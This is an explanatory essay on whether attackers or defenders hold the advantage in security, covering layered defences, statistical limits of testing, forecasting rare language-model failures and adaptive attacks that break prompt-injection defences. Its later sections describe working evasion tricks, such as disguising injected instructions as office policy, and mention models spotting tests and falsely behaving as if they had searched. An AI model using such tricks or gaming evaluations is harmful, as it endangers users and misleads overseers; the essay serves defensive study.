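Attackers have weakest links too. Chowdhury and colleagues (2016) give the example of several intelligence agencies pursuing a terrorist organisation. Only one agency has to uncover a plot, and one uncovered plot can expose the whole organisation. The Brighton bomber hid his device in room 629 of the hotel 24 days before it went off. If anyone had found it in that time, the attack would have failed, however well the rest had gone.

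The best-known version of this argument in computer security comes from Lockheed Martin, the American arms manufacturer. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divide an intrusion into seven steps, which they call the *kill chain*:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker chooses targets, for example by collecting names and email addresses from conference websites.
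2. Weaponisation: the attacker hides an exploit and a backdoor, a program that allows remote access, in an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the document reaches the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation: the exploit uses a flaw in the target's software to run the attacker's code.
5. Installation: the code installs the backdoor.
6. Command and control: the backdoor contacts a server that the attacker controls.
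7. Actions on objectives: the attacker copies data, damages something or moves on to other machines.

The attacker has to complete every step, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the intrusion. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that, contrary to conventional wisdom, attackers of this kind have no inherent advantage.

Their evidence is three emails that arrived at Lockheed Martin in March 2009. The first pretended to be about an aerospace conference and carried a PDF that exploited a flaw in Adobe's software, which Adobe had announced but not yet fixed. The second, a day later, advertised a conference on missile defence. The third had the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup" and carried a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to Microsoft. No patch or list of known exploits could have helped against it, and Microsoft did not release a fix until May. But the attackers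 could have changed more from one email to the next.

| Part of the attack | 3 March | 4 March | 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender's email address | A | A | B |
| Network address it came from | C | D | D |
| Flaw | known, in Adobe software | same | unknown, in PowerPoint |
| Encryption of the hidden files | method 1, key 1 | method 1, key 1 | method 1, key 2 |
| Backdoor and control server | E | E | E |

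The defenders recognised the parts they had seen before and blocked the third email on delivery. The attackers wasted a new and presumably expensive exploit because they had reused old parts to save on the rest of the attack.

This is a company's account of its own success, and it could not include the intrusions its team missed. The defence also relied on attackers repeating themselves. Hutchins and colleagues argue that attackers have to reuse tools to keep their costs down, which was reasonable when people had to write each tool by hand. That argument is weaker if AI makes new tools cheap. The defence also offers little against an attacker's first visit, when there are no earlier emails to compare. Even the email of 3 March went to five people who had all received similar ones before.

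Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, argues that once intruders are inside, the defender needs to notice only one sign of their presence to start a response, and the more machines they take over, the more signs they leave. If an intrusion takes seven steps and the defender has a 20 percent chance of noticing each, the chance of noticing at least one is 79 percent. The same formula gives the chance that at least one gap is open, but here it favours the defender. If the chance per step is 1 percent, the total is only 7 percent. As Bejtlich admits, the defender's advantage depends on how much the defender can see, and security teams often don't own the machines they would need to watch. The defender also has to notice in time, since an alarm at the seventh step may come after the data has been taken.

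Attackers have budgets as well. Guido (2014), in *C2*, a message to a mailing list for security researchers, disputes the usual slogan on the grounds that attackers can't invest equally in every way of breaking in, staying in and controlling what they have taken. They settle on methods that work in most places, and a defender can concentrate on those. (His company was building a product for this purpose.)

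### Layers, and the trick that passes all of them

The defender's dilemma and the intruder's dilemma are compatible. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* describes the chance of a breach as an "OR-of-ANDs". Any one path into the system will do, but an attacker has to complete every step along it. Lohn gives a formula for the simplest case. If *p* is the chance that a single defence fails, *n* the number of defences that each attack must pass, and N the number of independent attempts, then the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

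L = 1 − (1 − *p*^n)^N.

With only one defence, this is the formula for the one open gap. Each further defence multiplies the attacker's difficulty, which is why *defence in depth* uses several safeguards in series. In Lohn's example, ten poor defences each fail 43 percent of the time, yet the chance that any of five attacks gets through them all is only one in a thousand. By the same formula, a defender facing five million independent attacks would need 27 such defences to keep the chance of a breach that low. Defences cost money and annoy the people who work behind them, but this millionfold increase in attacks requires only 17 more.

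The formula assumes that the defences fail independently. An email agent might have three safeguards: a filter on incoming mail, a model trained to ignore instructions in its data, and a check on outgoing messages. If each stops 90 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets through all three.

Now suppose that a single trick, such as wording the instructions as routine office business, gets past all three safeguards, and that 2 percent of attacks use it. Each safeguard still stops 90 percent of attacks overall, so a tester who checked them one at a time would not notice the shared weakness.

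| How the safeguards fail | Attacks that pass all three | Chance that at least one of 100 attacks passes |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.1% | 10% |
| Independently, except for one trick used in 2% of attacks | 2.1% | 87% |
| All on the same 10% of attacks | 10% | over 99.9% |

In the bottom row, three safeguards protect no better than one. The middle row is probably closer to real systems, but it overstates their safety because it assumes that attackers find the trick by chance. An adaptive attacker who has discovered the trick will use it every time, and every attack will then get through. A common cause can therefore help a defender who has many separate gaps to close, because they tend to be closed together, but it can badly hurt a defender who depends on layers.

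Layers are also weaker against attackers who learn from their attempts. Suppose an attacker who has beaten one of the ten poor defences can always beat it again. Lohn shows that the expected number of failed attempts is then *n*(1 − *p*)/*p*, or about 13, which an attacker could make within a day. Without learning, the attacker would need more than 4,600 attempts on average.

In this version, detection saves the defender, because every failed attempt is a chance to notice the attacker. Lohn considers 100,000 attackers who face 15 defences. Each defence takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5 percent of attempts. The chance that anyone gets through unnoticed is less than 5 percent, and doubling the rate of detection would cut it to around one in a hundred million. If the defender noticed nothing, all 100,000 would eventually get in. Lohn also assumes that the attackers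 don't share what they learn and that a defender who catches one of them can repair every defence that attacker has broken. An AI developer cannot always make such repairs, because it may know which text worked against a model without knowing why.

### How investment and skill move the balance

International security scholars call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence-defence balance*. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens to it when both sides spend more. In their simplest model of computer attacks, a system has N vulnerabilities, the attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. The attacker can expect to know

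A × (N − D)/N

vulnerabilities that the defender doesn't. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, this is 0.9 if each side finds one, 2.5 if each finds five, 0.9 again if each finds nine, and nothing if each finds all ten. More spending helps the attacker at first, because the two sides are unlikely to find the same vulnerabilities. Later it helps the defender, who is running out of vulnerabilities to miss.

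Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a country that builds a wall along its border. Half a wall has much less than half the value of a whole one, since the invader can walk round it. Brian has only just started his wall. Putting his 10,000 bugs and Paddy's single bug into the formula gives the same 0.99 as before.

The defender does not always gain in the end. Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are enough to produce the pattern:

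- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, some points are left that the attacker covers better.
- The attacker succeeds overall by succeeding at a single point, and fails by failing at all of them.

A software patch meets the first condition, because attackers can no longer use a bug once it is repaired. A language model trained to refuse one wording of a request may still obey another, so an AI developer can address a gap without closing it. The second condition requires a finite list of gaps. A fixed piece of code has such a list, but it is much less clear whether one exists for all the sentences someone might send to a model.

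In this model, better tools for finding bugs have the same effect as more money on both sides, so they could favour the attacker for a while before they favour the defender. If the tools lead everyone to the same bugs, the defender gains sooner. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) also treats AI's net effect as an open question and expects it to vary from tool to tool.

Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, distrusts general claims of this kind. She thinks the balance exists only for a particular operation between particular opponents, and depends heavily on how well each side can manage complicated technology. Her main case is Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It used four zero-days in Windows, so the attackers had no trouble finding gaps, but breaking machinery takes much more than getting into a computer. In a Belfer Center policy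 brief on the same research, Slayton estimates that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it achieved rather little. She attributes most of the offence's apparent advantage to simple goals and badly managed defences.

Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* defends the older view, at least for the internet as a whole, where it finds that attackers have been ahead for decades. An attacker can use one good exploit against many organisations, while most defenders protect only their own. It proposes defensive measures that each protect many organisations at once. This is compatible with Slayton's argument, because a well-run company may be able to beat a given intruder even though, across thousands of companies, some intruder always finds one that is badly run.

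### When the slogan holds

The slogan that an attacker needs only one gap is close to the truth when that gap gives them everything they want. The marketing email that made an agent bury a contract deadline was one such attack. It had only one step, so there was no other step at which to stop it. The slogan is least accurate for a long operation inside somebody else's network, where the intruder has to get many things right and leaves traces of each. Stuxnet's makers, for example, arguably needed luck more often than the engineers at Natanz did.

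Between these extremes, the answer depends on whether failed attempts hurt the attacker. An attacker who can retry undetected and learn from each failure will get past almost any fixed set of layers. If the defender notices failed attempts and repairs the gaps they exposed, persistence becomes risky for the attacker. Varian reaches a similar result when he adds an attacker to his model. If the attacker's costs are higher relative to the potential gain than the defender's are, the attacker gives up, and the defender has to do only enough to keep deterring attacks, without closing every gap.

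A defence that must work the first time loses much of this help. Lockheed Martin's team stopped a new exploit because the same attackers had already sent two emails with the same backdoor. Without those emails, the team would have needed another safeguard that happened to work against an unknown exploit. Layers still help, as does a system small enough to check completely, but the defender has to judge beforehand whether the layers share a weakness, without a real attack to reveal it.

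## What can testing say about failures nobody has found?

A defender who has to judge a system before anyone attacks it often has only test results in which nothing went wrong. The defender can use those results to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the system fails. This limit is higher than most people expect, and it holds only if later use resembles the tests.

### The rule of three

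Suppose a system fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the system would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing all *n* trials. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate when no failures are seen, and call this the *rule of three*.

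An email agent that handles 3,000 test messages without a mistake may thus still fail once in 1,000. At that rate, a million messages from real users would produce about 1,000 failures. To lower the bound to one in a million, the tester would need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failed.

The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts how many failures users will meet by multiplying a measured failure rate by the expected number of queries, for each of three definitions of failure. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers in which the model failed to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. None of them would have covered the agent that left a contract deadline out of its summary.

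### Kinds of failure that turned up once

A tester who has found failures can use them to estimate the chance that the next trial will show a new kind. The *Good-Turing estimate* of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of trials. If 12 kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 10,000 trials, the estimate is 12/10,000, or 0.12 percent, which is about one new kind every 830 trials.

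This works because we can pick any one of the 10,000 trials at random and treat it as the last. It would have revealed a new kind of failure only if it showed a kind that no other trial did, which is true of 12 of the 10,000 trials.

The 0.12 percent is the combined chance of all the unseen kinds of failure. There could be one kind that turns up about once in 830 trials, or a thousand kinds that each turn up about once in 830,000. The defender would need one repair in the first case and a thousand in the second.

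Ecologists use the same estimate for the chance that the next animal they catch belongs to a species they have not yet recorded. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied it to *fuzzing*, in which a program called a fuzzer runs other software on random inputs to find failures. (He is not the Böhme who modelled the weakest link with Moore.) He ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. Each path through the code counted as a species, and a path that crashed the program would have been a separate species. The chance of finding any new path is therefore an upper limit on the chance of finding a new crash. He estimated the total number of paths with a separate formula that also uses the number of paths seen exactly twice.

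| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

AFL never crashed the library in 973 million inputs. If the inputs were independent, the rule of three would give a lower limit for crashes alone than the table does, but the Good-Turing estimate also shows whether the fuzzer is still reaching new parts of the program. At 12 hours, the tester had good reason to continue, but the six days after the first day added only about two percentage points.

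These estimates can be some way off. At 12 hours the estimate was about 6,370 paths in total, but by the end of the week it had settled at 5,408. AFL had therefore already found about 91 percent of the paths at 12 hours, and the estimate had erred on the side of caution by overstating how many remained. Another of Böhme's forecasts was too low. Ten minutes into the run, he projected that AFL would have reached 71.7 percent of the program's statements five minutes later, but it reached 83.3 percent, because AFL builds on inputs that have already reached new parts of the program and so makes progress in bursts.

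All of these figures describe only the inputs that AFL can generate. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate covers an attacker only if they have similar or fewer resources than the tester and their fuzzer is no more efficient.

### Why reliability grows slowly

A program should fail less often as testers find and repair its bugs. If a single bug makes a share *r* of all tests fail, the chance that it survives *t* tests is e^(−*rt*), which falls quickly as testing continues. But in work published in 1984, Edward Adams reviewed the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems and found that the system as a whole improved much more slowly.

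*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains the difference. Paddy's bugs were all equally hard to find, but some real bugs are much harder to find than others. The paper shows that in a large program with such a mixture, the failure rate after *t* tests is about *k*/*t*, where *k* is a constant.

A hypothetical program with 60 bugs illustrates the mechanism. Ten of the bugs each cause a failure in one test in 100, another ten in one test in 1,000, and so on down to ten that each cause a failure in one test in ten million. Testers fix each bug the first time it causes a failure.

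| Tests run | Bugs found | Remaining failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17 | about 1 in 210 |
| 10,000 | 27 | about 1 in 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 37 | about 1 in 21,000 |

After 10,000 tests, the bugs that strike once in 100 or once in 1,000 tests are gone. About four of the ten bugs that strike once in 10,000 tests are left, and they cause most of the remaining failures. Ten times as much testing makes the program ten times as reliable but finds only ten more bugs, so the number of tests needed rises exponentially with the number of bugs found. With ten times as many computers, the testers would find the first 27 bugs in a tenth of the time, but they would find only 37 in the original time.

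Brady and colleagues argue that testing leaves a program with roughly the same number of bugs at every level of rarity, even though real programs don't start that way. They find this pattern among the rarer bugs in Adams's data. They also show that *k*/*t* is the best a tester can hope for. A company that wants software to run for 10,000 hours between failures must expect to test it for at least 10,000 hours, and often for longer.

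Brady and colleagues use "Murphy's law" to mean that debugging removes the fewest bugs consistent with passing the tests, so bugs outside the area the testers concentrated on remain. They also report from their own experience that when a team passes "tested" software to another tester, that person often finds several important bugs quickly. The flaws that AI models found in Firefox in 2026 fit this pattern.

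### How rare a failure can anyone rule out?

Some systems must be far more reliable than this kind of testing can establish. Aircraft control software may need a probability of failure of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in ten billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to measure that. A tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, the wait would still be 114 years.

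Measuring how fast reliability improves and extending the curve shortens testing too little to make it practical. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.1 percent over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. The figures for the other five programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These estimates all assume that the trend continues, which no one could check.

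Another shortcut is to build a system from several parts, test each to a modest standard, and multiply their failure rates. Three independent programs that each fail once in 1,000 would fail together once in a billion. Butler and Finelli reject this as well, because demonstrating independence at such low rates would require the same impossible amount of testing. Anyone who multiplies the failure rates of an AI system's filters faces the same difficulty.

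Systems that rarely act and that testers can check quickly are an exception. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula would give a test lasting 16 days. Flight control, by contrast, takes ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that measurement is possible in at least one meaningful case but probably not practical in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. A system may well be more reliable than that, but its owners have no way of knowing.

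### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

AI developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, and its users may then send billions a day. By the rule of three, even if a test of that size finds no failures, there could still be a great many in use. But a language model's answers are partly random, so a query that produced a safe answer may have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. Testers can measure that chance, which gives them information that a crash test does not.

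Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it the *elicitation probability*: the share of a model's answers to a given query that show the unwanted behaviour. They use it as follows:

1. They draw a sample of queries, say 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out the tiny values.
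3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. They fit a straight line and extend it to queries too rare to have appeared in the sample.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives some reason to expect a straight line. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the riskiest query in a hundred has a one-in-a-million (10⁶) chance of eliciting the behaviour, and the riskiest in a thousand has a one-in-10,000 (10⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will succeed about once in 60 tries, far more often than any of the 1,000 test queries.

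Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, and mostly measured the chance that the model under test would give one particular harmful answer. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72 percent were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed by much more. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

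They also found that a model can be unsafe as a whole even when each query is very unlikely to cause harm. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of producing the harmful answer, the chance that at least one does is 86 percent.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same source, and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues had checked it only up to a thousandfold increase in queries. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used it to forecast how likely a model was to begin its answer with an offensive word, given real user prompts that the dataset's makers had marked as toxic. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

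They give two main reasons the forecast can be wrong. The line may be a curve, which could make the forecast too high or too low. Or later use may include a rare kind of prompt that the sample lacked, which makes the forecast too low. A kind that makes up 0.3 percent of prompts will usually be absent from a sample of 44 and present in a set of 891. If a model's behaviour on common prompts has little to do with its behaviour on the rare kind, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the result. Jones and colleagues' forecast can anticipate a worse example of a known kind of failure, but not an unknown failure mode of this sort.

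Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its failures follow the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. The method needs a safeguard, because training without one improved the forecasts partly by making the model worse, and the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11 percent to over 50 percent. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

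Other methods from 2026 estimate the small probabilities themselves with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and then corrects for the difference. With 500 samples, it can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. If 500 trials of the original model produced no harmful answers, they would show only that the rate was probably below 0.6 percent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that more precise estimates of this kind could serve as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

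In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer and had the new model write it instead. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and compared the rates with those after release. Over three releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. Where a rate changed by half or more, they predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, their predictions were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model.

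Williams and colleagues' least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model does a sum with its web browser and behaves as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the test set-up and the real service. They also point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10 percent.

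### Attackers do not draw at random

These methods mostly treat later inputs as further draws from the same source as the tests. That is reasonable for ordinary users, most of whom are not trying to make anything fail, but an attacker looks for the inputs that the tests missed.

Suppose one email in a billion would make the agent forward its user's mail to a stranger. Random testing will almost certainly miss it, and the estimated failure rate in ordinary use will be very low. But an attacker who works out the wording can send that email to every user of the agent, and it will succeed nearly every time. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of ordinary inputs that cause a failure, but not on how quickly someone can find such an input.

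Attackers also have better ways to search than guessing. The rare prompts in the password game came from a program that repeatedly adjusts a text to make a leak more likely. They made up 0.3 percent of Schwarzer and Niekum's test set because the experimenters chose that proportion, but a real attacker with the same program might send only prompts like these.

Testers can also search this way instead of sampling. Jones and colleagues warn that an optimising program may find failures so rare that they would never occur in practice, and may miss real ones because it searched the wrong sort of input or got stuck. The first error matters less against an attacker, who can make a rare input common. The second is serious, and it raises the question of which kinds of attack a test has covered, as opposed to how many inputs it tried.

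A defender might instead apply the Good-Turing estimate to recorded attacks. If 12 of the last 10,000 attacks each used a method that appeared only once, about 0.12 percent of the next attacks should use a new method. This estimate is fair as long as the same attackers keep choosing methods in the same way. But once the defender repairs the common weaknesses, the attackers have to try something else, and the old record no longer describes their behavior.

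### When use differs from the test

Even without an attacker, a system's users may not behave like its testers. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sources of prompts can be almost identical by the usual statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. Suppose one real prompt in ten million is of a kind absent from the tests. Few comparisons of the test prompts with real ones would detect this, but a service that receives ten billion prompts will receive about a thousand of that kind.

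Williams and colleagues list ordinary causes of such differences, including world events, seasons and new tools connected to the model. In their study, the artificial environment mattered more than changes in what users asked. They estimate that if the test environment had matched the real one perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is encouraging because engineers can improve the environment, but the result comes from successive models in one product line and is weak evidence about a model that can do something its predecessors could not.

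A model may also recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues add that models have exploited loopholes in evaluations more often. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of traditional tests as tests, against 5.4 percent of real conversations. It labelled their simulated conversations as tests at a rate much closer to that for real ones. Simulation removes many of the clues, but it cannot reproduce a situation that has never arisen, such as one in which a model could gain something unavailable in any ordinary chat.

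### Where the estimates help

The estimates are most reliable for accidental failures in familiar use. A company estimating how many customers will get a wrong answer next month has no adversary to worry about, and last month's conversations are a good guide.

They also help testers decide how to spend their effort. Böhme's figures show when another day of fuzzing is likely to be worthwhile. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model as the automated attacker. The forecasts picked the better model 63 percent of the time, and 79 percent of the time when the difference between the two was large. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right 54 percent of the time, so the gain is modest.

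A developer can keep measuring after release. Williams and colleagues repeated their measurements on real conversations and so discovered the 21-fold error and its source. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming queries, so that developers can see a model getting closer to some behaviour before it happens. Both methods require a period of use in which failures are still tolerable.

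An estimate that new kinds of failure are common deserves more trust than an estimate that they are rare. If random testing finds a new kind of failure every 830 trials, an attacker who knows what to look for will probably need fewer, and the defender can delay the release on that evidence alone. If random testing finds nothing in a million trials, the system is probably safe for ordinary users, but testers still have to attack it on purpose.

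## How often does a new defence survive its first serious attack?

Researchers have tried hard to break many defences that looked sound to their designers. Cryptography has the most useful record of these attempts, because cryptographers publish their designs and invite outsiders to attack them, so we can count the designs that held as well as those that failed.

### Sixty-nine designs under public attack

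Large quantum computers, if anyone builds them, could break much of the cryptography that protects internet traffic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore asked cryptographers for replacements, and in 2017 it admitted 69 submissions to the first round of a public competition. Bernstein (2023), a cryptographer with his own designs in the competition, later counted the submissions that attackers had broken. He called a submission broken if a known attack on its smallest version took less work than breaking AES-128, a widely used encryption standard.

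By November 2023, attackers had broken 48 percent of the 69 submissions, including 25 percent of those that survived the first round. These percentages imply that 21 designs were broken in the first round and 12 later. So about 70 percent of the designs survived their first year or so of public attack, but a quarter of those had a weakness that attackers found only afterwards.

NIST's experts failed to pick the sounder designs. Attackers have broken 36 percent of the submissions they chose to keep in the competition, compared with 25 percent of all those still intact after the first round. Part of the difference may be that cryptanalysts had more reason to study a likely standard than a rejected design. If so, some of the rejected designs are unbroken only because few people have attacked them, and more than 48 percent of the 69 designs are unsound.

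Some breaks in Bernstein's sense are modest shortfalls that a longer key would fix, but SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, failed completely. Its designers submitted it to NIST in 2017, and in July 2022, after three rounds of review, NIST kept it for further study in a fourth. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key for its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a theorem from 1997 that nobody had connected with the problem, and years of expert review had missed this failure mode.

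NIST chose AES from fifteen candidates in an earlier competition in 2000, and cryptanalysts have attacked it ever since. The best-known attack on the full cipher, published in 2011, is only about four times faster than trying every possible key and would still take far longer than the age of the universe. AES shows that a design can hold for a quarter of a century, but people cite it because it held, so it is poor evidence of how often that happens.

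Bernstein (2024) does not blame competitions for the failures, and can think of many more among algorithms chosen without a competition. Schneier on Security's *You Can't Rush Post-Quantum-Computing Cryptography Standards* (2023) predicts further breaks and recommends building systems that can easily swap one algorithm for another. The recommendation is sensible, but swapping algorithms cannot protect messages that an eavesdropper recorded before the swap and can now read.

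### From altered images to language models

Machine-learning defences have done worse. Much of the early work concerned *adversarial examples*, inputs such as photographs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Attackers usually find the alteration by computing a gradient, which shows how each small change to the input would affect the classifier's answer. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that some defences only made the gradient useless, so the classifier could still make the same mistakes but the standard attacks could no longer find them. They developed three techniques to get round this and broke seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Tramèr and colleagues broke a later group of defences in 2020.

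Defences for language models then repeated much of this history, according to Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Their team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the work later appeared in the programme of the conference USENIX Security. They attacked 12 well-known defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences were of four types:

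- *Prompting.* Spotlighting marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay attention to it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO adds a safety instruction that a program has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- *Training.* Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- *Filtering.* Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate classifier to flag suspicious text.
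- *Secret knowledge.* Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, scores how well it worked, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

1. A program used gradients to choose better words, one at a time. They tried this only on RPO and consider such methods unreliable for text.
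2. In reinforcement learning, a language model wrote an attack, saw the result and its score, and tried again, for five rounds. Training then adjusted the model towards whatever had scored well. There were 32 such sessions for each test case.
3. In an evolutionary search, a language model rewrote the best attacks from a growing pool, and another model rated the results from 1 to 10. Each search could query the target up to 800 times.
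4. More than 500 people competed for \$20,000 in prizes in an online contest with 40 challenges.

### The results

Seven of the 12 defences can be added to almost any model. Nasr and colleagues tested these on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads text that an attacker may have planted. AgentDojo comes with a static test, whose attacks use a fixed template. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the static test and the evolutionary search each succeeded, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed when nobody attacked it.

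| Defence added | Static test, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
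| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The other five defences did no better. The MetaSecAlign paper had reported that 2 percent of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo's static test, but the search reached 96 percent. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in 98 percent of cases against RPO, in 100 percent against Circuit Breakers and in every case tried against StruQ. They also got past Data Sentinel every time, although the Data Sentinel paper had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

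PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but the agent completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with it, so users might well turn it off. Bernstein describes a similar problem in cryptography, where a competition required a uselessly high level of security and produced an algorithm that was slower than necessary. He counts this as a security failure if applications respond by using weak cryptography or none.

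The successful attacks were often simple. Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, so the attacker presented the malicious action as a prerequisite for that request. The reminder then gave the model another reason to take the action. An attack on the Protect AI filter mentioned a company policy of logging every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain file. The filter looks for text that resembles an attack, but this text read like office administration, as the EchoLeak email had.

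MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. Nasr and colleagues first attacked MELON on the model Llama 3.3 without using knowledge of how it worked, and succeeded in 76 percent of scenarios. With a description of MELON, the attacking model added a condition telling the agent to ignore the malicious instructions if its task was to summarise, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

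The human competitors beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69 percent of them. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two scored below the search.

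### Why the static tests misled

GPT-5 Mini is the clearest example. With no defence added, AgentDojo's static attacks never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios. A researcher who added a worthless defence and ran the static test would have measured an attack success rate of zero and might have credited the defence.

Many designers also build a defence by training a model or tuning a prompt on a collection of known attacks, then test it on a similar collection. A good result shows that the defence can handle attacks like those in the collection, but attackers look for ones the collection leaves out.

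Some designers had gone further and tested their defences with automated attacks. But they usually ran a general-purpose attack program from earlier work, with little computing time and without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues think this is a lower standard than researchers applied to image classifiers a decade ago.

But their own comparison has the weakness that Chouldechova and colleagues found in many others. The static test sends one prepared attack to each scenario, while the search may send 800, so the two columns for Gemini differ in the number of attempts as well as in whether the attacker can adapt.

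### One round against fifteen

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, separated these two effects. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one AI model attacks another. In one, the defender reviews research papers and the attacker, writing as an author, tries to get a bad paper accepted. In another, the defender is a coding assistant that must not reveal an earlier user's password. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's previous replies, but the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones.

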